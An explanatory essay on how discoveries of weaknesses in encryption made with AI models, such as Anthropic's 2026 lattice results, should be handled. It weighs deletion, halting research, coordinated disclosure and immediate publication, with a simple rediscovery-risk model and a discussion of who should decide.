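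The same thing happened in the summer of 2026, when a researcher named Simon claimed to have an efficient quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which is about hidden symmetry. According to fprox, in *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*, a correct algorithm could have threatened ML-KEM and, less directly, ML-DSA, because earlier work had linked the problem to lattices. About two weeks later, in August, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved that Simon's argument could not lead to an efficient solution, as the security company Keyfactor explained. fprox added "update: No!" to the headline.

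During those two weeks, a company that believed the claim might have postponed its move to post-quantum cryptography and kept using RSA, which a quantum computer could break much more easily. An announcement from a large AI company would presumably have persuaded more people than Simon's did. Anthropic had learned in July that checking a result can take four times as long as finding it. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* cited Keegan Ryan, the Trail of Bits engineer who had found the mistakes in Google's checking program, as saying that quantum attacks are hard to verify because the machines that would run them do not exist.

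Murray's objection still has some force, because review does not require secrecy. Other researchers disproved both Chen's and Simon's claims after publication, and in Simon's case they took no longer than Anthropic's private reviewers. The private review did give readers an independent verdict on the first day, which was worth waiting two weeks for. But the secret was partly out from 26 November, and Anthropic's silence over the next four days helped cause the kind of false alarm that a review should prevent.

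### The warnings of 2 December

Two days after the lattice papers, the NSA, CISA and the US Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. They had assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". In its own notice the same day, the NSA described a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. It urged everyone who owns, runs or supplies national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the move to quantum-resistant encryption (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

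The two descriptions are compatible. The NSA's included the danger from quantum computers as well as the new discoveries, while the joint statement covered only the discoveries. The NSA was also addressing people who guard military and intelligence secrets, some of which must stay secret for decades. The joint wording rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'* paraphrased that wording as neither immediate nor widespread, which is a stronger assurance than the agencies gave.

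The agencies did not identify the affected cryptography. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) noted that the agencies also gave no timetable or technical requirements. The public does not know how the discoveries work, how much computing power an attack would take, or when the details will be published.

Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, drew attention to the gap that evening. "Yes, we were briefed on something," he wrote on X, adding that it was a big deal but he could not yet give all the details. When somebody asked what was affected, he advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was. When another user asked whether 2,048-bit RSA had been broken, he replied that there were worse things, then deleted the reply. A few hours later he wrote that "we're not doomed" and that there was still time. He has said that the briefing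 was unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers.

Bitcoin, which uses elliptic curves to authorise payments, fell as much as 14% after his posts, from about $59,300 to about $50,900. Torpey (2026), in *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning*, lists other possible causes, including the official statements and the sudden movement of coins from four accounts that had been idle since around 2010. Traders who had borrowed money to bet on rising prices had to sell, which probably made the fall worse. Cloudflare's own shares rose about 12% at one point, according to *Vertrauliches Briefing sorgt für Aufsehen* (2026). Cloudflare sells security services, so its chief executive's warning was also good for business, though the company also brought forward its deadline for full post-quantum security from 2029 to 2027.

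The day before the official statements, Prince had told Nolan that results of this kind would have to be "very carefully shared with critical parties" before publication. His posts show how hard that advice is to follow. They revealed nothing an attacker could use, but they gave investors a reason to sell without giving anyone the means to judge the danger. Kaminsky also announced a flaw without describing it, but he could offer a patch the same day.

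Others tried to work out the secret. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography, read the NSA's guidance and concluded that the common 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", in a blog post he described as hastily written. Critics replied that the NSA had dropped one of those curves, P-256, from its approved list years earlier, so its absence from the new guidance was no evidence of a discovery. Cybernews' *No longer a drill* reports that Kobeissi called the idea a hypothesis and thought the warnings were serious but no reason to panic. The experts quoted in Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) had seen no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption, but still recommended moving quickly to new algorithms.

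Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued a joint statement supporting the government's guidance and calling on organisations to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards as soon as possible (Arab News, *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*). *Cloudflare CEO Issues Urgent Warning Over Internet Encryption* (Robinson, 2026) also lists SpaceX. The companies did not describe the discoveries either. OpenAI has told its researchers to stop using its models on mathematics that could break encryption.

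Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded more calmly to Anthropic's lattice papers and left its advice unchanged, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*. It still advises organisations to finish planning by 2028, move their most important systems to post-quantum encryption by 2031 and move the rest by 2035. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has long taken a cautious approach that the lattice result supports. It recommends combining post-quantum encryption with a conventional scheme, and the post-quantum schemes it recommends include FrodoKEM, which uses unstructured lattices.

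### Why a broken assumption cannot be patched

If somebody finds a fast way to factor large numbers, RSA can't be patched. Longer keys may help against a modestly faster attack, as they would have for HAWK, but users have to switch to a scheme based on a different mathematical problem if the attack is much faster.

Cryptographers have to design the new scheme and spend years trying to break it. NIST's effort to standardise post-quantum schemes has taken nearly a decade, and some of the candidates failed. A laptop could break one of them, SIKE, in an hour. Programmers then have to add the chosen scheme to their software, and both ends of a connection must support it before either can use it. For signatures, the organisations that issue certificates must also issue new ones. In MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the company QuSecure adds that migration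 is slow because many applications and devices contain their own copy of the encryption code, so an organisation has to find every copy and update each one separately.

A browser maker can send an update to most of its users within weeks, but an electricity meter that checks signatures with a built-in chip may need a visit from an engineer or have to be replaced. The NSA recommended isolating and monitoring systems that operators cannot upgrade immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

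The American timetable reflects these difficulties. A June 2026 memo requires federal agencies to use post-quantum methods for agreeing on keys in their most important systems by the end of 2030, and for signatures by the end of 2031. The remaining systems have until 2035. If an attack on RSA became public tomorrow, most of these systems would still be using the old encryption.

Even a completed migration cannot protect messages that somebody has already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read it later. Suppose a hospital sends a patient's records in 2029 with a key protected by an elliptic-curve scheme, and the records should stay private for 30 years. Anyone who recorded the transmission can read it if a method of breaking the scheme becomes available before 2059, even if the hospital replaced its encryption in 2030. Signatures are less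 exposed, because an attacker who learns to forge them in 2035 gains little if nobody accepts the old kind any more. This is a good reason to replace the methods for agreeing on keys first.

Recorded traffic makes it harder to decide when to publish an attack on encryption. An embargo on an ordinary software flaw can end once most users have installed the patch. Publishing an attack on encryption would expose old recorded messages no matter how long the discoverer had waited, though fewer of them would still be sensitive. Keeping the attack secret protects those messages only until someone else finds or steals it. CBS News pointed out that AI companies have proved vulnerable to hackers, so a method of breaking encryption might not stay safe on their computers.

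Organisations can at least reduce the number of new messages at risk. In the hybrid arrangement that CIRG recommends, two computers agree on one secret with a conventional scheme and another with a post-quantum scheme, then combine the two into a single key. An eavesdropper has to break both schemes to calculate that key, so the traffic stays private even if one of them is weak. CIRG also advises engineers to build systems that let them replace one scheme quickly without rebuilding the rest. Organisations can take both measures without knowing what the AI companies found, but a hybrid protects only messages sent after it is switched on.

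## Delete, stop looking, disclose or publish: the arguments tested

On 30 November 2026, the day Anthropic published its lattice papers, The Information reported that OpenAI had told its researchers to keep its AI models away from similar work. The site had reviewed an internal message from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. According to the Free Press Journal, Chen warned that a breakthrough against encryption could "melt the internet" and do more damage than the PHP flaws did in October. He told staff not to ask the models cryptography questions or use them for open-ended research of their own in the field. Other reports said that OpenAI now shares its internal work on breaking encryption only with people who need to know.

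OpenAI has not confirmed the report or released the message, and accounts of the message's scope differ. ANP's *OpenAI waarschuwt voor AI bij wiskundige vraagstukken* described a wider ban on using the models for mathematical and algorithmic problems. Stephanie Palazzolo, who broke the story, clarified that OpenAI was not halting its cryptography work entirely. Either way, the instruction restricts the search without deleting any result.

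The Financial Times then reported that the NSA had made a similar request to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Heise's *KI-Forschung an Kryptografie*, the agency wanted them to pause this research and leave it to closed teams that work closely with it. The request came before the November rumours began. Sabah's *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026) noted that nobody had officially confirmed the request, and that a discovery other than the lattice result had prompted it. It is not known whether Chen was responding to the NSA.

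### Why a discoverer might stay silent

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. The information may be detailed, like the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, or only a general idea. Bostrom added that drawing attention to a potent idea can raise the risk even if the idea is already public. Google hid its quantum circuit in March 2026 but announced that it existed, and an outsider published one of nearly the same size two months later. For silence to work, a discoverer may therefore have to hide the discovery's existence as well as its details.

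Bostrom recognised that convenient exceptions could weaken the norm of truthful reporting, and thought this might be the best reason to allow none. He did not conclude that secrecy is usually right.

A second argument for silence comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg. Suppose several people can each publish a discovery, and each will do so if they think it would do more good than harm. Whether it is published then depends on the most optimistic of them, who may have misjudged the danger. If five companies hold the same discovery, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

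In 1939, Leo Szilard asked fellow physicists not to publish measurements of the neutrons that uranium releases when it splits, because the measurements suggested a chain reaction was possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and the Americans then released their own results.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position talk to one another and defer to the group instead of acting alone. Their argument supports joint decisions more than it supports silence. Deletion can also be unilateral, since one person with the only copy can destroy it against everyone else's judgement, and nobody can reverse that.

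The case for silence is strongest when there is no repair that disclosure could start. In 1995 the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, which differ in which problems computers can solve efficiently. In Cryptomania, strangers can agree on a secret key over a public line. In Minicrypt they cannot, though signatures still work and people who already share a key can still use it. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* raises the possibility that any mathematical structure clean enough to let strangers agree on a secret is also clean enough for an eavesdropper to break.

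Nobody knows which of these worlds we live in. If we live in Minicrypt, publishing a general attack on public-key encryption would leave people delivering keys by hand, the burden James Ellis set out to relieve in the 1960s. But even then a private warning would have some value, because banks and governments can afford couriers.

The risk of theft is a reason to delete the record rather than just keep it secret. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, reported that outside researchers had found bugs that let them read OpenAI employees' internal messages. The researchers said that the company at first disregarded their reports. In 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where employees discussed the technical details of OpenAI's models. SweClockers reported in *Open AI hackat* that the company told its staff and board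 but not the public or the FBI. If someone stole a method of breaking encryption in the same way, the public might not learn of the theft.

Employees can also leak. OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it suspected of passing details of its model designs to an outsider. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that they dispute the company's account. Whoever is right, OpenAI evidently doubted that its staff would keep one of its most valuable secrets.

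### Why a company might stop looking

Stopping the search is safer than deleting the result afterwards, because no hacker can steal, and no employee can remember, a method the company never found. Chen's comparison with PHP is also somewhat persuasive, since PHP's developers had a patch ready 71 days after the first report, while replacing a broken encryption scheme takes years.

The restriction applies only to OpenAI's staff. The company has released models that anyone can download and run, and the security firm Calif used another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to find the PHP flaws. If outsiders find a weakness in encryption with such tools, they decide whether to report it privately or post it online. OpenAI would have given up its chance to find the weakness first and done little to prevent others from finding it.

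Cryptography is also difficult to separate from the rest of mathematics. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) describes proofs that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late November, along with a new Google factoring algorithm of only theoretical interest. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson predicted that some of these advances would lead to algorithms that break current encryption. He was "virtually certain" that the laboratories already had such results, but much less confident about what they were. If he is right about the mathematics, a ban on cryptography questions would miss some of the dangerous discoveries, while a ban broad enough to cover all the relevant mathematics would stop much harmless research.

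Cryptographers have a more basic objection, because they trust only schemes that have survived many attacks. According to The Block, Vinod Vaikuntanathan wrote that using AI models to look for weaknesses "is a must", because defenders should find them before adversaries do.

A failed attack is evidence only if people hear about it. Suppose experts think there is a 10% chance that a scheme has a serious weakness, and that a leading model would find such a weakness half the time. After a failed search, the chance of a weakness falls to

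(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) ≈ 5%

If the company never reports the failure, everyone else still has to assume 10%.

Chris Peikert, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, made a similar proposal on 20 November, asking AI companies to give academic cryptographers their strongest models, with enough computing time to test them properly, and to publish the attacks that failed. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* quotes him on the current lack of information: "That uncertainty does real damage". It confuses decisions about which schemes to trust and could drive users away from sound ones.

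His two requests carry different risks. Publishing failures gives an attacker little beyond a list of approaches to avoid. Wider access would lead to more of the discoveries that worry Chen, and more people could each decide to publish them. Companies could reduce this risk by making academics agree on disclosure terms before the search begins, though the terms would have to let academics criticise the company and report weaknesses it would prefer to hide.

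### Why a discoverer might tell the repairers first

Coordinated disclosure assumes that someone else will find the method and that defenders need a head start on the repair. Evidence for the first assumption is growing. PostQuantum counted three independent efforts that produced attacks on three families of ciphers within days of one another in the summer of 2026. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs resolving the same open problem in complexity theory on the same day. One company may have hurried to publish after hearing about the other, so the timing is weaker evidence than it looks. But both had a proof, so neither could have suppressed the result alone.

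The second claim is true of almost any widely used technology, but a head start helps only if the people who get it can keep quiet. In the week before Anthropic published its lattice papers, the rumours caused more trouble than the results. Knodel blamed impatient commentators and thought everyone should have waited for the disclosure. She noted that, ironically, the launch of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) had fuelled the speculation. She advised journalists and policymakers to turn to independent cryptographers and standards bodies, and to accept that responsible communication sometimes means waiting.

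That advice is reasonable for two weeks, the length of Anthropic's private review, but much harder to follow for the years it takes to replace an encryption scheme. During a long silence, users cannot tell whether engineers are working on a repair or nobody has started one.

### Why a discoverer might publish at once

In a 2007 essay defending full disclosure, the security specialist Bruce Schneier argued that keeping flaws secret makes sense only if attackers cannot find them on their own and companies will pay to fix flaws that the public has never heard of. He considered both assumptions false. An insecure product mostly harms its users, so its maker has little reason to spend money until publicity makes the flaw embarrassing. Schneier accepted that private reporting could work, but only because finders could threaten to publish.

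Secrecy also favours insiders. Large, well-connected companies hear about a flaw and protect themselves, while everyone else stays exposed without knowing it, as smaller cloud companies did before Meltdown and Spectre became public. Full disclosure gives a town council and a global bank the same information at the same time, though the bank can usually act on it faster.

Specialists have long been suspicious of "security by obscurity", the idea that hiding how a system works protects it from attack. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, apply this suspicion to the debate about AI transparency. It is a reason to publish the design of an encryption scheme, because outsiders can then find its mistakes. It is a weaker reason to publish a working attack, which helps defenders only if they need the details to repair a system or to check that a new scheme resists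 the same method.

Immediate publication has worked well for theoretical results, such as Daniel Simon's claimed quantum algorithm of August 2026. According to PostQuantum (2026), Simon posted a revised version in October, and his critics had not withdrawn their proof against it. Both sides could argue in public at little risk because nobody had a quantum computer to run the algorithm on.

The cryptographer Matthew Green made a broader case for openness in July, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). He thought there could be no better time for AI to get good at breaking encryption, because the world is already replacing its old schemes and has not finished choosing the new ones. He argued that weaknesses found now would do less damage than the same weaknesses found in ten years. He made an exception if AI defeats every hard problem that public-key encryption could use, or if we live in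 Minicrypt, a hypothetical world where public-key encryption is impossible.

His argument is good for schemes that few people use yet. It would be weaker for an attack that broke RSA on today's ordinary computers. If the discoverer published it immediately, criminals could start using it the same day, and most users would need years to switch to another scheme.

### What remains after a deletion

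Deleting a model's output is less final than burning the only copy of a mathematical proof, which may have taken ten years of unusual effort, because the AI company still has the model. Anthropic's July results each cost about $100,000 and took days of computing, so anybody with the same model and a similar budget could probably get something close to a deleted result. The company could delete the model too, but it would lose a valuable product, and rivals would still have models of similar ability.

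The employees who saw the result also remember that it exists, even if they have forgotten the details. Knowing that it exists is itself a useful hint, as Craig Gidney argued about Google's circuit, and a former employee could tell a new employer in one sentence.

Deleting a method also makes it harder to defend against. IBM's designers kept differential cryptanalysis secret but used what they knew to strengthen DES. A company that has deleted its method cannot test replacement schemes against it, recognise an attacker who is using it, or help with repairs after a rival publishes. And outsiders cannot check that every copy is gone.

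Deletion removes the file that a thief would most want. It makes most sense for a company that cannot protect its secrets, has found something that others are unlikely to find soon, and knows of no repair that the details would help. Repeating an AI search costs little, so the second condition is doubtful for most AI discoveries. And if the company's security is so weak that it has to delete the result, thieves might also steal the model, which could produce the result again.

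### When disclosure beats silence: an illustration

A simple calculation with invented numbers can show how the speed of rediscovery affects the choice.

Suppose an adversary finds the method at an average rate of h per year, and the repair takes T years. Divide each year into n short intervals, with a chance of h/n of a find in each one. The chance of no find in T years is (1 − h/n) multiplied by itself nT times. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−hT). The chance of a find before the repair is therefore

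1 − e^(−hT)

Silence is assumed to leave users on their existing timetable, which for American federal agencies means finishing the move to post-quantum encryption by 2035, about nine years from now. Disclosure, which here means telling the repairers first rather than publishing everything, is assumed to get the work done in four years. According to MeriTalk, that is how long the agencies have to change how their most important systems agree on keys. Disclosure still raises the adversary's rate of discovery by 0.1 a year in both cases below, because more people know about the method and some may let hints slip.

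| Case | Choice | h | T | h × T | Chance of a find before repair | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast rediscovery | Silence | 0.3 | 9 years | 2.7 | 93% | 5.9 years |
| Fast rediscovery | Disclosure | 0.4 | 4 years | 1.6 | 80% | 2.0 years |
| Slow rediscovery | Silence | 0.02 | 9 years | 0.18 | 16% | 0.76 years |
| Slow rediscovery | Disclosure | 0.12 | 4 years | 0.48 | 38% | 0.82 years |

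The chance of a find rises with h × T, so the option with the smaller product is safer by this measure. That option is disclosure if it shortens the repair by a larger factor than it raises the rate of discovery. Here disclosure makes the repair 2.25 times as fast. It is therefore better when rediscovery is fast, because it raises the rate by only a third, but silence is better when rediscovery is slow, because disclosure then makes the rate six times as high.

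The two options are equal when 9h = 4(h + 0.1), which gives h = 0.08, or about an 8% chance in a year. Ablon and Bogart measured 5.7% for private exploits, which is below that threshold, while Herr and colleagues measured 21.9% for Android flaws, which is well above it. Neither figure concerns encryption, and both date from before AI could find serious flaws. According to the joint American statement of 2 December, as reported by The Paypers, AI abilities of this kind are expected to spread widely, including to criminals and foreign adversaries. If they do, h will rise over time, and the later years of a long silence will be the most dangerous.

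The last column of the table shows how long, on average, an adversary has the method before the repair is complete, counting zero if the adversary doesn't find it by then. The formula is T − (1 − e^(−hT))/h. By this measure, silence loses nearly all its advantage in the slow case. Silence more than halves the chance that an adversary finds the method, but one who does find it has longer to use it. When h × T is small, the average exposure is roughly hT²/2, so halving the repair time cuts the exposure to a quarter. Someone who worries about long, undetected spying should therefore value fast repair more than the simple rule suggests.

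The calculation also treats every find as equally harmful. After a disclosure, a find does less damage because users who have changed their encryption are safe and the rest may be watching for attacks. But a find does more damage if the method spreads to many criminals instead of one intelligence agency. If an adversary already has the method, staying silent doesn't prevent any harm, and only the repair time matters.

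People who are told may also misuse or leak the method. If m is the chance that one of them does, then in the fast case the method stays from adversaries with probability (1 − m)e^(−1.6) under disclosure and e^(−2.7) under silence. Disclosure is still safer unless m exceeds 1 − e^(−1.1), or about 67%. In the slow case, disclosure was already riskier than silence, and the chance of misuse or a leak adds to that risk.

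Recorded traffic changes the result most, because stored messages are at risk for as long as they stay sensitive, whichever option the discoverer chooses. At the rates for slow rediscovery, the chance that somebody finds the method in time to read medical records that stay sensitive for 30 years is 45% with silence and 97% with disclosure. Disclosure protects future messages because users switch to safe encryption sooner, but it makes eavesdroppers more likely to be able to read messages they have already recorded.

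For encryption, the discoverer can reduce this conflict by keeping the method secret and urging everyone to hurry, because users can make the repair without seeing the attack, as with Google's quantum circuit. This shortens T while raising h by less than sharing the method would. American and British officials did this in December. Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in use but did not identify them. According to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*, he said that 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection and that the existing timetable was good enough.

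### Who should decide

The company that makes a discovery usually decides first what to do with it, because nobody else knows about it. It knows how the method works and how hard it would be for another laboratory to repeat. But it also has a product to sell and rivals to beat, and others would suffer most of the harm if it chose badly. In *Why do AI companies always make their breakthroughs our problem?*, Guyatt approved of the companies' apparent decision to brief governments before the public, but asked whether they would pay for the new security measures that everyone now needs.

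Outside inspectors could reduce the conflict of interest if they are free to report what they see. Anthropic has agreed to give staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's, but it excludes categories such as model architectures because of the risk of leaks. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings from a similar trial. A company that found an attack on encryption could cite the same risk, with better reason, to hide it from inspectors. The inspectors would then have no say in what the company did with the attack, which is the decision that most needs outside judgement.

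**A single government** can bring together companies that would not otherwise share secrets, and it may know which adversaries are close to the same discovery. But its intelligence agency may keep the method for its own use, as the NSA did with EternalBlue. The arrangement the Financial Times described would increase this danger, because researchers in closed teams working closely with the NSA would presumably tell the agency before anyone else. Officials would also control how much the people responsible for repairs know. Apple, Microsoft, Google and other companies have received briefings but asked the government for more detail, according to Sabah.

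The NSA's public behaviour is partly reassuring. An agency that wanted to keep reading new messages encrypted with RSA or elliptic curves would have little reason to urge everyone to abandon those systems. But even after a faster migration, the NSA could still read traffic it has already recorded, as well as messages from people abroad who ignore the advice. The advice alone therefore cannot show whether an agency means to exploit the method or only wants time for repairs. Secrecy can also serve both purposes, as IBM's secrecy about DES did.

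The best protection against this is to tell the people who would fix the flaw before the agency or at the same time. The NSA could keep using EternalBlue only because Microsoft did not know about the flaw. If the people who maintain encryption software learn of an attack on the same day as the NSA, officials can ask them to keep quiet but cannot stop them from starting work on a replacement.

**Several governments** acting together would give foreign users more reason to trust the result. A Brazilian company that depends on RSA has no say in American decisions and may doubt that American officials weigh its interests. But each government that learns the method may also use it, and the agencies best able to assess the method are often the ones with the most to gain from it. The British assurance is less independent than it seems because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, which kept public-key encryption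 secret for more than two decades and works closely with the NSA.

**An independent body** such as CIRG has no traffic to intercept, and its members serve in a personal capacity and come from the United States, Europe and Asia. But when CIRG launched, Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026) pointed out that the group's website did not explain how it would choose cases or publish its findings, or whether it had any formal authority. The Block noted that several members also have ties to the cryptocurrency industry. These ties give them relevant expertise, but also a financial interest in what the public believes about elliptic curves.

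CIRG is better placed to judge a discovery than to control it. A company could show the method to a few CIRG members, the main software maintainers and the defensive agencies of more than one country on the same day. The panel could then set a date for publishing either the details or a reason for further delay, and apply the same rule to every company. Nobody could force a government to respect the date, but officials would at least have to ask for an extension openly. This would also reduce the unilateralist's curse, because companies with the same discovery would bring it to the same people instead of each deciding alone.

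People who can make a repair should hear about a discovery before others do. The American government is bringing in AI developers, cloud companies, chip makers and operators of critical infrastructure. That list omits the volunteers who maintain encryption libraries, although their code runs inside many of the products the others sell. Large investors and customers should not hear early merely because they have a lot to lose. Bitcoin fell by as much as 14% after the warnings in December, so anyone who knew they were coming could have made a lot of money without breaking any encryption.
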